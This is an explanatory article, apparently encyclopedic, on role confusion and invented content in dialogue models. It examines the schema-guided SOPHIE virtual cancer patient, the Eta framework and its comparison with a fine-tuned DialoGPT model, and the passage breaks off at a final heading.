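# Role confusion and invented content in fine-tuned dialogue models, and whether schema-guided designs prevent them

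## How dialogue models are trained, and what role confusion and invented content are

A dialogue model is a computer program that produces the next reply in a conversation. Most recent ones use a neural network trained on a large body of text, and developers often assign the model a role, such as a shop assistant or a hospital patient. Two kinds of error recur. Role confusion is when the model produces a reply that fits the other party's role. Invented content, usually called hallucination in the literature, is a statement that isn't supported by the facts the model was given. Some designers argue that building a model around a schema, an explicit description of the conversation, prevents both errors.

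Kane, Giugno and colleagues (2022) at the University of Rochester reported a case of role confusion in *A Flexible Schema-Guided Dialogue Management Framework*. Their schema-guided system, SOPHIE, is a virtual cancer patient with whom doctors can practise difficult conversations. For comparison, they fine-tuned an existing neural network on transcripts of people playing cancer patients. The network was supposed to play the patient but sometimes replied as the doctor. Kane and colleagues mention this in a single sentence, without saying how often it happened, and relate it to the tendency of such networks to produce false or contradictory statements.

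### Why a training patient must stay in role

The people in those transcripts were standardized patients, who are trained to play the same patient consistently so that clinicians can practise on someone who is not ill and examiners can compare candidates. The work takes long preparation and much emotional effort, and Kane and colleagues say this is why communication training for doctors varies so much in quality and availability. A virtual patient, the software version, would be cheaper and always available.

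For the 2026 study *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, psychiatrists played patients from a role sheet that described the patient's clinical background, behaviour, manner of speaking and patterns of resistance. The sheet also included rules for what to share freely and what to hold back until the interviewer asked directly or had earned some trust. It left out the scoring key for diagnosis and treatment.

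Role confusion and invented content both spoil a training exercise with a simulated patient. A patient that starts to talk like the doctor gives learners the words they were supposed to find for themselves, and one that makes up a symptom can lead them to pursue the wrong diagnosis. Designers still guard against both errors. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic, the instructions forbid the patient model to switch into the role of doctor, evaluator, observer or record writer, or to fabricate facts, examinations, diagnoses or treatment histories.

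### Training on the next word

The network that Kane and colleagues used was DialoGPT, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, built at Microsoft from the general text model GPT-2. They collected about 147 million conversations from comment threads on the website Reddit, some 1.8 billion words. They joined all the turns of each conversation into one long text and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Call the tokens x₁ to x_N, let the first m of them be the conversation so far (S), and let the rest be the reply that a person actually wrote (T). Training adjusts the network so as to raise this sum, over all the examples:

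$$\log p(T \mid S) = \sum_{n=m+1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded next token, given all the text before it. Suppose a patient in the data said "the pain is in my chest". The word "chest" adds −0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Zhang and colleagues write the formula as a product of probabilities, which becomes a sum after taking the logarithm. Every turn after the first is treated as a reply to the turns before it, so DialoGPT learned to continue a conversation from either side.

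Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller set of examples. For the patient model, Kane and colleagues used transcripts from VOICE, a research project on communication in cancer care. They used only the patients' turns as replies, gave the network the five preceding utterances as context, and passed through the data five times. Those five utterances are the context window, the text that a network can take into account when it produces a reply. Something the patient said ten utterances ago therefore has no influence on the reply unless someone has repeated it since.

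They stopped at a perplexity of 6.53. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts text it did not train on:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(x_k \mid x_{<k})\right)$$

where K is the number of predicted tokens and x_{<k} stands for the tokens before the k-th. A value of 6.53 means that the network was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among six or seven equally likely tokens. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains the same quantity as a cost of storage: the average of −log₂ p is the number of bits per token that a perfect coder would need if it used the network's predictions. For a perplexity of 6.53 that comes to about 2.7 bits.

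Low perplexity does not guarantee that a virtual patient will stay in its role. Perplexity is calculated on transcripts that people produced, in which the patient always talks like a patient, and not on the model's own replies.

Text prediction is still the foundation of much newer systems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI methods as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Developers now add further training that rewards replies that people like or that solve a task, so the sum above is now only part of what shapes a chat model.

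### What the formula leaves out

The sum has no term for who is speaking or for what is true. Training penalizes a false word, or one that belongs to the other speaker, only if it makes the recorded text less probable. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Am I Me or You?* about the dialogue models of their day, which developers trained only to generate a plausible continuation. In one of their examples, a model playing a guest in a fantasy role-playing game was talking to a thief and announced that it was the thief itself and had come to steal. At the position of the mistake, the model gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23.

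Training can lead such networks to keep an internal record of who is speaking, even if nothing in the training objective requires it, because that information helps predict the next word. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this record in 25 models with openly available weights. Li and colleagues placed the same text in a message from the model, the user or the system (the developer's instructions), so that only the message header differed. In 13 of the 25 models, the internal representations distinguished the model's own message from the others. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own when asked, and none of the other 12 could. When Li and colleagues overwrote a few internal directions that carried the record in six of the models, those models stopped claiming their own messages. About half of the 25 models had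 not learned to track the speaker, at least by this test.

The header is also a coarse label. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists the four roles that chat formats provide: system, user, assistant and tool. There is no "patient" role, so a developer who wants a patient describes the character in the instructions, and the replies still go out under the assistant's header. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a matching pattern inside the network, where role-play characters keep a core of the assistant's features and differ from it increasingly in the later layers. An assistant's habits of advising and explaining are closer to a doctor's role than to a patient's. That may make the patient harder to play consistently, though none of these works tested this on patients.

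*Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking, notes that the training text includes errors and fiction, and that training has no explicit mechanism for distinguishing them from fact. A model playing a virtual patient could give wrong answers about that patient even if it had learned only true sentences, because what is true of one patient in the transcripts can be false of another.

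### One conversation, three failures

An invented example shows how the failures differ. The patient file describes Ellen, 67, who has lung cancer and has had radiation treatment but no surgery. It mentions a son and no other relatives. A doctor asks how she is sleeping, and the model, playing Ellen, answers that the pain wakes her most nights. This answer is acceptable. The table lists the model's output for the rest of the conversation.

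| The doctor's turn | The model's reply as Ellen | Failure | Source it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks who helps at home | Her sister Carol moved in last month | Invented content | None directly; the patient file offers no support |
| Asks about earlier treatment | Surgeons removed part of her lung in spring | Contradiction | Patient file |
| Offers a stronger painkiller for the night | No need, she sleeps right through | Contradiction | Her own earlier turn |
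| Says that the tumour has grown | Asks how much the doctor would like to know about the prognosis | Role confusion | Assigned role |

Naming the source matters because researchers use "hallucination" to mean different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions would not. Liu and colleagues therefore ask that every evaluation state what counts as the truth, which part of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in a reply is then true, false or unknown, and the reply is a hallucination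 if at least one claim is false.

By this definition the lung operation is a hallucination. The sister is a less clear case because the file doesn't mention her, so we can't know whether she exists unless the designer has added a rule that anything the file omits is false. An older distinction covers both cases. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, instead measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. That is little use for Ellen, because no training data can settle whether she has a sister. The file is a better standard, but how strictly to apply it depends on the exercise, since no file can cover everything a doctor may ask. A made-up sister may be harmless in a lesson on breaking bad news but a serious fault in an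 examination where the candidate must find out who can care for the patient at home.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the reply is a question, which makes no claim that a fact-checker could mark as false. Shuster and colleagues class mistaken identity as a form of contradiction, which fits the guest who claims to be a thief but not the patient who asks the doctor's question. A conversation full of role confusion can pass a test for invented content, so a design that prevents one failure must be tested separately for the other. Role confusion also occurs in models newer than those of 2021. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) reports it in conversations between pairs of language models, including some that played doctor and patient.

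### Pipelines and schemas

DialoGPT is an end-to-end model, which turns a conversation into a reply with no separately built steps in between. The older alternative is a pipeline, which *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) divides into four parts. The paper describes these parts for booking systems, but they work equally well for Ellen.

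1. Understanding turns the other party's words into a compact code for what they do. "The tumour has grown. How are you holding up?" becomes a piece of bad news about the scan plus a question about feelings.
2. State tracking updates a running record of the conversation. Ellen now has her result, and a question is waiting for an answer. In a booking system the record would hold the customer's wishes (Japanese food, city centre) and requests (the phone number).
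3. The choice of action, which engineers call the policy, uses the record to pick the next step: Ellen admits that she is frightened and asks what happens next.
4. Wording, or language generation, turns that step into a sentence.

Some systems merge two neighbouring parts into one network, such as those that choose the action and the wording. Keeping the parts separate lets a developer read what passes from each one to the next. If Ellen cheers up at the news, the developer can check whether the first part misread "grown" as "gone" or the third part chose badly. The separate parts can still be neural networks. Takanobu and colleagues tried both learned networks and simpler methods for them, and a network that does the wording can add an invented sister as easily as an end-to-end model can.

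Schema-guided systems are built around an explicit description of the conversation. The word "schema" has three meanings in this literature, and a result about one kind of schema may not hold for the others. For Kane and colleagues, whose program Eta runs SOPHIE, a schema describes an event by specifying who takes part, what they want, which conditions hold, and which steps to expect in which order. In much work on booking assistants, it is a list of data fields that the system has to fill, such as a date and a destination. In other work on task dialogues, it is a flow graph, a chart of the possible turns in a conversation with arrows from each turn to those that may follow it.

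## What a schema-guided design rules out by construction

Kane and colleagues attribute SOPHIE's advantage over the fine-tuned network to Eta's schema-guided design, which let them write the rules and replies with one character in mind. A program that can only deliver lines written for a patient cannot talk like a doctor, and anyone can check this part of their explanation without an experiment. The argument is sound, but it covers less than it seems to and depends more on the lines than on the schema.

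### From scripts to LISSA

The idea of a schema comes from psychology. *Schema-Based Dialogue Management* (Kane, 2024), the doctoral thesis that describes Eta most fully, traces it to Frederic Bartlett, who used it to study how stereotyped perceptions differ between cultures. Marvin Minsky's frames and Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's scripts brought it into artificial intelligence in the 1970s. Frames represented typical objects, and scripts represented typical sequences of events, such as a visit to a restaurant. Given that a customer ordered and later paid, a program with the restaurant script could infer that the customer had probably eaten.

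Conclusions drawn from a schema can be wrong. In Kane's example, a person with a gun in a bank fits the schema for a robbery but turns out to be a security guard. Schemas in this tradition are expectations about what usually happens, and they don't prevent anyone from saying or doing something else.

The Rochester group first used schemas to run conversations in LISSA, a virtual partner for practising social skills. *Managing Casual Spoken Dialogue Using Flexible Schemas, Pattern Transduction Trees, and Gist* (Razavi, Schubert and colleagues, 2017) compares LISSA's schemas to Schank and Abelson's scripts, but notes that LISSA's also guide behaviour. Their steps usually come in groups of three, in which LISSA asks a question, the user replies, and LISSA comments on the reply. *Dialogue Design and Management for Multi-Session Casual Conversation with Older Adults* (Razavi, Ali and colleagues,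 2019) extends this design to many more topics. In its sample conversation, LISSA asks what the user had for breakfast, comments on the answer, and moves on to ice cream. LISSA later grew into a general program called Eta, in which a designer makes a new character by supplying new schemas and pattern rules.

### A schema and the program that runs it

In plain English, the schema with which SOPHIE asks about her test results looks like this:

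- Event: I ask you about my test results.
- Goal: I want to know the answer to "What do my test results mean?"
- Step 1: I put that question to you in some natural wording.
- Step 2: You reply.
- Step 3: I react to your reply.

The original uses a logical notation close to English, in which "me" always stands for SOPHIE and "you" for the user, so every step belongs to one of the two. The schema language also has sections for lasting facts (the user is a doctor), conditions that should hold throughout (the avatar has cancer), and conditions before and after the event. Designers can give a condition a necessity value between 0 and 1. At 1, Eta starts the schema only if the condition holds. At 0.5, a missing condition counts against the schema, but other conditions can outweigh it. The published test-results schema has none of these extra sections, only the event, the goal and the three steps.

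An expected step can also have a certainty value, c, which determines how long Eta waits for it. Kane gives the waiting time in seconds as

$$T = -30 \ln(1 - c)$$

Eta waits about 15 seconds for the user before moving on if the certainty is 0.4, about 69 seconds if it is 0.9, and indefinitely if it is 1.

Once a speech recogniser has turned the doctor's words into text, Eta handles the turn as follows.

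1. Pattern trees reduce the text to a gist clause, a short sentence that makes sense without its context. Ali, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Computational Linguistic Measures, Dialogue System and the Development of SOPHIE*, give an example from an earlier version, in which SOPHIE asks whether she should take stronger pain medication. If the doctor answers "Yes", the gist clause is "I think you should take stronger pain medication."
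2. The gist clause goes into the fact store, which holds what is true at the moment, what has happened so far and some general knowledge.
3. The planner compares the facts with the steps it expects. If a schema's goal is already met, it can skip the schema. LISSA, for instance, drops a question about whether the user has been to a certain barbecue restaurant if the user has just named it as a favourite.
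4. Another set of pattern trees matches the gist clause to a reply that the designers wrote in advance, or to a subschema, a small schema for a side topic. If the doctor mentions chemotherapy, SOPHIE may switch to a subschema in which she asks about side effects.

A pattern tree is a branching set of word patterns, and SOPHIE's previous turn determines which branches apply. One of Kane's patterns, from a conversation about the weather, requires "get", "lot" and any word for rain, in that order, with at most two words between one term and the next. It matches "We get a lot of rain during the spring", which the program then turns into the gist clause "The weather where I live is rainy during spring." It would not match "It pours from March to May".

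### One doctor's turn, read three ways

In one conversation from the pilot study, SOPHIE asked what her results meant, and a medical student answered that there was bad news and that the cancer had grown and spread. This is step 2 of the schema, and what SOPHIE does in step 3 depends on the gist clause.

Given a correct gist clause, such as "Your cancer has spread", the reaction trees select a reply written for that news. SOPHIE answered that these were not the words she had wanted to hear, that her pain had prepared her for the worst, and that she wanted to know what it meant for her. Her question leads to the prognosis, which the student is supposed to practise explaining.

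If the student's sentence matches no pattern, there is no gist clause. Eta can then ask for a repetition, or give a default reaction attached to the schema and move on. Elsewhere in the pilot, a student explained at length that the treatment had not worked and that there might be no other. SOPHIE said she was having trouble understanding and asked for a clearer version. The student tried again, mentioning radiation and the size of the tumour, and SOPHIE gave a fitting reply.

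A wrong gist clause is more dangerous. For example, if the speech recogniser wrote "gone" for "grown", a pattern could pick out "the cancer has gone" and produce the gist clause "Your cancer is gone." SOPHIE would then say how relieved her family will be. The mistake can also affect later turns. According to *A Virtual Conversational Agent for Teens with Autism* (2018), LISSA stores every gist clause so that it won't ask for something the user has already told it. If a stored clause is false, a program that works this way may skip a question the user hasn't answered.

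SOPHIE talks like a patient in every one of these cases, even when she has understood the opposite of what the doctor said.

### The exact guarantee

Let R be the set of all replies that the program can produce, let h be the conversation so far, and let f be the rules that choose a reply. Then

$$f(h) \in R \quad \text{for every } h$$

If every reply in R fits the patient and not the doctor, the program's output fits the patient in every possible conversation, however badly the rules misinterpret what the doctor says. An end-to-end network instead gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, so fine-tuning on patients' turns can make a doctor's line rare but cannot remove it.

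The condition on R is easy to break by accident. An author writing polite ways to close a topic might not notice that "Is there anything else you wanted to ask?" is normal from a doctor but odd from a patient. Templates are a bigger risk. Razavi and colleagues explain that LISSA's templates typically combine fixed words with words taken from the user's input. A patient's template might read "I'm worried about", followed by whatever the doctor has just mentioned. If the doctor mentions "your cancer" and the program copies the phrase without changing the pronoun, the patient says "I'm worried about your cancer", which is a doctor's sentence. With templates like this, R contains every way of filling the open slots, which is too many for anyone to read through.

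The schema itself doesn't provide this guarantee. An author could put a doctor's question into step 3, and Eta would deliver it, even with "the user is a doctor" among the conditions. A system without a schema can have the same guarantee. One candidate is NPC Editor, a tool Kane describes that uses statistical matching to pick a character's next line from a prepared set. If all the lines in the set belong to the patient, it can't speak as the doctor either.

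A schema does give the patient an agenda. SOPHIE raises her test results, prognosis and treatment options whether or not the doctor thinks of them. This gives a learner something to respond to and makes SOPHIE more realistic than a patient who only answers questions.

### What written replies can still get wrong

A reply can be consistent with the patient's character without answering the question. Ali and colleagues tested an early version of SOPHIE with eight practising clinicians, four of whom said it jumped between topics. When asked about her current painkiller dose or drugs she had taken before, SOPHIE named her current medication and went on to her test results, because the designers had written no replies for these questions. One clinician found the jumps "a little bit jarring". The later pilot had similar cases. In one, SOPHIE said she was afraid of not being there for her family,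 and a student responded in the way the exercise is meant to teach, by saying that family was clearly very important to her. SOPHIE's reply, that these things can be hard to predict, did not acknowledge what the student had said.

Repetition is another weakness. In one exchange, a student offered to explain what the scan showed. SOPHIE asked for a different phrasing, and the student complied. SOPHIE asked again, and the student repeated the same sentence word for word. After a third failure, SOPHIE changed the subject. A hard-of-hearing person might behave this way, but such an exchange teaches the student little about breaking bad news.

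A fixed list of replies gives better protection against invented content. A reviewer can check each line against the patient file once, and a sister who isn't in the file will never appear. But a line that is true in answer to one question can be false in answer to another. Ellen, the lung cancer patient from the earlier example, has had radiation but no surgery. If a doctor asks about surgery and the rules misclassify the question as one about radiation, the reply is "Yes, and it wore me out," which implies that Ellen has had an operation. Replies that name their subject ("The radiation wore me out") avoid this problem but sound stiff.

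Two written replies can also contradict each other. Razavi and colleagues list possible reactions to a user whose favourite food is Thai. In one, LISSA prefers Japanese food, and in another its favourite is also Thai. These cannot both be true of the same character, and the program can choose differently on different runs. This hardly matters in casual conversation, but in an examination it would mean that two candidates meet different patients, which standardized patients are meant to prevent.

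A schema author has to compare replies in pairs to rule out conflicts between them. Kane counts 66 subschemas in which SOPHIE makes a statement. With one line per subschema, there are 66 × 65 / 2 = 2,145 pairs to compare, and many subschemas have several wordings. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that SOPHIE repeated certain replies and occasionally gave inconsistent ones.

### How much of the logic SOPHIE used

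Kane's thesis argues that a plan-based system with an explicit store of knowledge would not contradict itself if its inference rules are sound. This is true of a system that checks each reply against its facts before delivering it, but SOPHIE did not do this.

Eta can translate a gist clause into a logical formula and draw conclusions from it, but this step is optional. Kane and colleagues write that for SOPHIE the gist clause was often enough to choose a reply, and Kane's diagram of the SOPHIE configuration omits the components for logical parsing and inference. In their place, a simpler set of about 200 pattern rules derives small facts from a gist clause, such as that the doctor has been explicit or has told SOPHIE something about her condition. Some schemas branch on these facts. If SOPHIE describes her pain and the doctor shows no empathy, her next reaction is stronger, and after three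 failures she asks for a break.

Eta used far more of its logic for another character, which talks with a user about blocks on a table. *History-Aware Question Answering in a Blocks World Dialogue System* (2020) describes how Eta tidies up the wording of the user's question, derives a logical form from it, and works out the answer from where the blocks are now or were earlier. The reliability of that answer depends on the parsing and the record of the blocks, whereas the reliability of SOPHIE's answers depends on the pattern match and the author's memory of what the other replies say. A designer can put "the avatar has cancer" into a SOPHIE schema, but no component checks the reply against that condition.

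For a later version of SOPHIE, Kane used ordinary English for every section of the schemas except the steps, reasoning that this kind of conversation doesn't need strict planning from goals and conditions. This is reasonable for a patient who mostly reacts and asks questions. But it means the argument that schemas prevent contradiction applies only to what Eta could do, and doesn't show that SOPHIE avoids it.

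### Three degrees of constraint

Designers who find prewritten replies too narrow can use a language model for some of the system's work. Eta allows this separately for each component. Kane notes that if every component uses a language model, Eta becomes a "generative agent", which perceives, plans and speaks by prompting the model. Systems described as "schema-guided" can therefore have quite different guarantees.

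| Design | Impossible | Less likely, but possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules choose a written reply | Role confusion and unwritten facts, if every line fits only the patient and has no open slots | Contradiction | Authors write every pattern and line; unforeseen wording leads to missed questions |
| Rules choose the act, a model words it | Choosing an act outside the schema | Role confusion, invented content, contradiction | Authors write the schemas and background facts; replies need checking |
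| A model receives the schema as input and writes freely | None of these failures | All of them, and skipped or reordered steps | Authors write one description; coverage is widest |

Written replies can take little work per topic. Kane and colleagues report that someone without expertise in AI learned the pattern language within a week and then needed 15 to 30 minutes on average to write the pattern tree for a new topic. At that rate, SOPHIE's 37 topic trees would take about 9 to 19 hours. That estimate excludes two general trees, with 265 patterns for statements and 442 for questions, as well as 103 subschemas and consultations with experts in palliative care. LISSA took longer per topic. Three developers made about 120 trees for the version for older adults, and each topic took around half a day.

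The work also continues after the topics are covered, because people can phrase the same thing in so many ways. In the pilot, the rules extracted a correct gist clause from only 39% of the students' turns. Other hand-built systems had problems as they grew. Razavi and colleagues describe SimCoach, a virtual adviser for military personnel, which chose among several hundred small dialogue networks by estimating future rewards. Its developers had to define so many rewards that they gave their next system a much simpler dialogue manager.

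Letting a model word the replies solves much of the coverage problem, but it gives up the guarantee about roles that written replies provide. In the later hybrid SOPHIE, the schema still decides what the patient does next, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 writes the sentence. One schema has SOPHIE doubt the doctor's prognosis, and its background facts include an uncle Fred who outlived his own prognosis. The schema can give the model a specific sentence to rephrase ("Can I trust your prognosis?") or leave the reply open. Either way, the model might mention Fred naturally or invent details about him. The schema still named the patient as the speaker, but according to Kane, the most common failure was that the model replied as the doctor.

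Kane dealt with this by having GPT-4 check each reply and generate a new one if it found a fault. *eta py*, the page for Eta's code, lists a version with a GPT-4 check as experimental. A check of this kind lowers the rate of errors without bringing it to zero. If the first model slips with probability p, the checker misses a share m of the slips, and the replacement slips with probability q, the remaining rate per reply is

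$$p\,m + p\,(1-m)\,q$$

This leaves out false alarms and assumes that nobody checks the replacement. With made-up values of p = 5%, m = 10% and q = 1%, the rate falls from 5% to about 0.5% per reply. Over a conversation of 30 replies, with independent errors, the chance of at least one slip falls from 79% to 15%. That may be good enough for practice at home, but an examination board would probably want a lower one. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model may have a much smaller p, but this has to be measured because the design no longer settles it.

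Giving the schema to a model as input is the loosest arrangement, and what it guarantees depends on whether the model picks from written replies or writes its own. Kane describes the schema attention model, a network for tasks such as booking a hotel. It receives a flow chart of the conversation and predicts which point in the chart best matches the dialogue so far. If each point has a written reply and the network can only pick among them, the set R is closed again and the guarantee about roles returns, although the network can still pick the wrong step. If the model writes freely, the schema is only an instruction that the model can fail to follow, as when a prompt tells a chat model to be a patient and never to act as the doctor. The simulated clinic MentalHospital uses instructions of this kind.

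*Dialogue Distillery* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which draws on work on a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, reports that chatbots relying on a language model alone had more breadth, flexibility and fluency than traditional dialogue trees, but at the time were slow and often not factual. They were also much easier to extend. An instruction to stay in the patient's role takes a minute to write and applies to every topic the doctor might raise, including those for which SOPHIE has no hand-written pattern.

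## The direct comparison of a schema-guided patient with a fine-tuned model

Kane and colleagues compared SOPHIE's written replies with those of their fine-tuned network, and crowdworkers rated SOPHIE higher on every question. Kane and colleagues present this comparison, the only direct one between the two designs for a simulated patient, as evidence for the schema-guided approach. The network belongs to an early generation of dialogue models, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The two patients also differed in much more than the schema.

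### How the test worked

The conversations came from a pilot study of SOPHIE as a teaching tool. Fifteen people talked with SOPHIE twice each, producing 30 conversations with 397 turns in total, and another 15 formed a control group that did not use it. Kane and colleagues describe all 30 participants as medical students. *Validating a virtual human and automated feedback system for training doctor-patient communication* (Haut, Wohn and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same pilot, since the numbers and the sample conversation match, but it lists only 12 medical students. The others were nine nurses, four residents in internal medicine, two physician's assistants, two psychologists and a hospital chaplain.

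Nobody in the pilot talked with the neural network. Kane and colleagues produced its replies afterwards, in four steps.

1. They dropped every turn in which either of two annotators had found a serious speech-recognition error. This removed 89 turns and left 308.
2. For each remaining turn, they gave the network what the participant had just said and SOPHIE's line before it, and let the network write the next reply.
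3. They showed crowdworkers the same two utterances with both replies, one from "Patient A" and one from "Patient B". Chance decided which system was which.
4. They collected ten ratings of each reply on four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In total, 167 native English speakers took part.

The crowdworkers never saw the rest of the conversation. The table gives the mean ratings.

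| Statement about the reply | SOPHIE | Fine-tuned DialoGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fluent and natural | 4.15 | 3.49 | 0.66 |
| It is consistent with her having understood the preceding turns | 3.29 | 3.03 | 0.26 |
| It is consistent with her role as a cancer patient | 3.78 | 3.30 | 0.48 |
| It expresses appropriate emotions | 3.60 | 3.06 | 0.54 |

All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of scores by their ranks. The test assumes the 308 items are independent, but they came from 15 people, and many came from the same conversations, so the real uncertainty is larger than the test implies. The gaps of around half a point are still unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for understanding is half that size and less certain.

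### How often SOPHIE understood the doctor

The two annotators, whom Kane and colleagues call experts, also judged how well SOPHIE had followed each turn. They had helped design SOPHIE's pattern rules, so they knew well what the rules should have done, but they also had a stake in the result. They worked independently and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 for gist clauses and 0.71 for replies (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

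By their count, the rules extracted a correct gist clause in 39% of turns, a wrong one in 20% and none in 41%. SOPHIE replied appropriately in 49% of turns, asked for clarification in 28% and replied inappropriately in 24%.

When the rules extracted a gist clause, right or wrong, 72% of SOPHIE's replies were appropriate. Those turns make up 59% of the total, so they contribute about 42 percentage points to the overall rate of 49%. The other 7 or so points come from turns without a gist clause, where roughly one in six replies was appropriate. (This estimate is rough because the figures include a correction for speech-recognition errors.) SOPHIE's success therefore depended largely on whether a pattern matched. Kane and colleagues agree, and name gist extraction as the main bottleneck.

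SOPHIE's two fallbacks made up for only some of these failures. Participants were frustrated when it asked for clarification after a long explanation. Its default reactions fitted badly when the participant had asked a question, mentioned something important or expressed empathy, which is when a learner most needs a fitting response.

SOPHIE gave a believable but only partial answer even in an exchange that Kane and colleagues chose to show her at her best. A participant asked her how much she would like to know about the prognosis. She replied that she felt anxious, that her condition seemed to have got worse and that she wanted to know what this meant for her. Haut and colleagues report that asking how much a patient wants to know was one of the skills that the pilot's examiners scored.

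The crowd's ratings for understanding reflect this pattern. SOPHIE's replies fell into two clusters, one rated well and one rated badly, so few were rated near the mean of 3.29. Ratings of the network's replies did not split this way. Kane and colleagues suggest that the good cluster consists mostly of turns with a gist clause, and they expect better extraction to raise the average. They also note that earlier virtual patients had reached 60% to 80% reply accuracy. Most of those systems handled history-taking, in which the doctor asks and the patient answers, whereas SOPHIE also raises topics and has to handle the doctor's responses.

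The people who talked with SOPHIE rated her more harshly than the crowd raters did. In Haut and colleagues' survey, participants agreed that her replies were relevant to her illness, but they did not find them fluent, natural or logical, and did not think she talked like a real patient. A likely reason is that they sat through whole conversations. A polite request to repeat something reads well on its own, and the crowd's fluency rating of 4.15 reflects that, but it no longer seems natural the third time in a row. The synthetic speech is unlikely to be the reason, because participants found her voice realistic.

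Ratings of single replies can also make a neural network seem better at conversation than it is. When Zhang and colleagues tested DialoGPT on Reddit threads, they found that judges may prefer one version of it to the replies people had written. They thought this was probably because many of the human replies were erratic or referred to internet jokes the judges did not know. Such a preference does not show that DialoGPT is better at conversation than people are.

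### The missing count of role confusion

Kane and colleagues write that the network would "sometimes confuse its role in the dialogue", but they do not report how often this happened, and the role ratings cannot show it either.

SOPHIE's lines were written for a patient, so role confusion should be close to impossible, yet SOPHIE scored 3.78 rather than 5. Raters must have marked SOPHIE down for something else, perhaps for replies that no real patient would give at that point in the conversation. The network could have lost points for the same reason, rather than for role confusion.

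A rough calculation shows how little the rating pins down. Suppose the network's patient-like replies were as convincing as SOPHIE's, at 3.78, and every doctor-like reply scored 1. The share s of doctor-like replies then follows from

$$3.78\,(1-s) + 1 \cdot s = 3.30$$

which gives s ≈ 0.17, or about one reply in six. But if the network's patient-like replies were a little less convincing and scored 3.40, the same average would need a share of only 4%. Both assumptions are plausible. An annotator who marked each reply as "patient", "doctor" or "could be either" would have settled the matter in a few hours.

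The comparison is also harder to interpret because Kane and colleagues discarded "not applicable" answers to the questions about role and emotion. Their example for the role question is a patient who asks "Could you repeat that?", which a person in any role might say. SOPHIE made requests of this kind in more than a quarter of her turns. Leaving them out is fair when testing whether she ever talks like a doctor, but it favors her when judging how convincing she is as a patient, because it removes many of the turns in which she had understood nothing.

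None of the four statements concerned facts. Raters did not check replies against a patient file and could not compare them with anything said more than two utterances earlier. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about invented content or contradiction. A test of single turns would also miss most of SOPHIE's own inconsistent replies. Kane and colleagues rely on earlier work by others for the link between role confusion and invented content.

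### Advantages on SOPHIE's side

Kane and colleagues used a small network, the medium version of DialoGPT, which has 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The choice was defensible at the time because the largest version, with 762 million, did not consistently beat it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But current chat models are far larger, and their developers also train them to follow instructions such as "you are the patient". DialoGPT had no such training, and nobody gave it a description of SOPHIE.

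The fine-tuned model also had very little context. It received the five preceding utterances during fine-tuning but only two in the test, and Kane and colleagues do not explain the change. They joined the utterances with a marker for the end of a turn, so the model had to infer from the words alone who was speaking. If Ellen says "I'm not sure" and the doctor answers "That's all right," either of them could have said either line, and a model given only those two lines cannot tell that the patient speaks next. Three more utterances would often have made this clear. SOPHIE's program didn't have this problem, because it kept a plan and a record of the whole conversation.

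The contexts also favoured SOPHIE. In every item, the participant was responding to a line SOPHIE had just said, often a question from her schema. Her developers had written patterns and reactions for the answers they expected to that question. The fine-tuned model had to continue a conversation that SOPHIE had been leading.

SOPHIE's designers read the VOICE transcripts to anticipate what doctors might say and to make SOPHIE's replies realistic. They also consulted palliative care specialists and used feedback and transcripts from an earlier trial of SOPHIE. Both patients therefore drew on the same corpus, but only SOPHIE's lines were written by people, who could discard a bad one before anyone heard it. SOPHIE's largest lead was in fluency, as one would expect, because sentences that a person has written and revised are usually fluent whatever mechanism selects them.

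Some features of the test helped the network instead. Kane and colleagues tried different generation settings for it and kept those that gave the best replies. Each test item also started from a conversation in which the patient had behaved like a patient, so the network's mistakes did not carry over into later items. In a real conversation, if the network had talked like the doctor, it would have confused the participant and made the next turn harder for both of them.

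It is hard to say which system benefited from discarding the 89 turns. SOPHIE's patterns fail to match garbled text, but SOPHIE then often asks the doctor to repeat the sentence, which is the right response. A network that always produces some answer might have done worse.

The ratings also didn't measure control, which was the reason Haut and colleagues gave for choosing schemas. They explain that a language model might go "off the rails", and a patient who does so cannot reliably give each learner the same chances to practise a particular skill. Testing this would require comparing whole conversations and counting how often those chances came up. The pilot's teaching results don't compare the two designs either. Participants who had practised with SOPHIE communicated better afterwards than the control group, but the control group had no training, and nobody practised with the network.

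### What the network learned from

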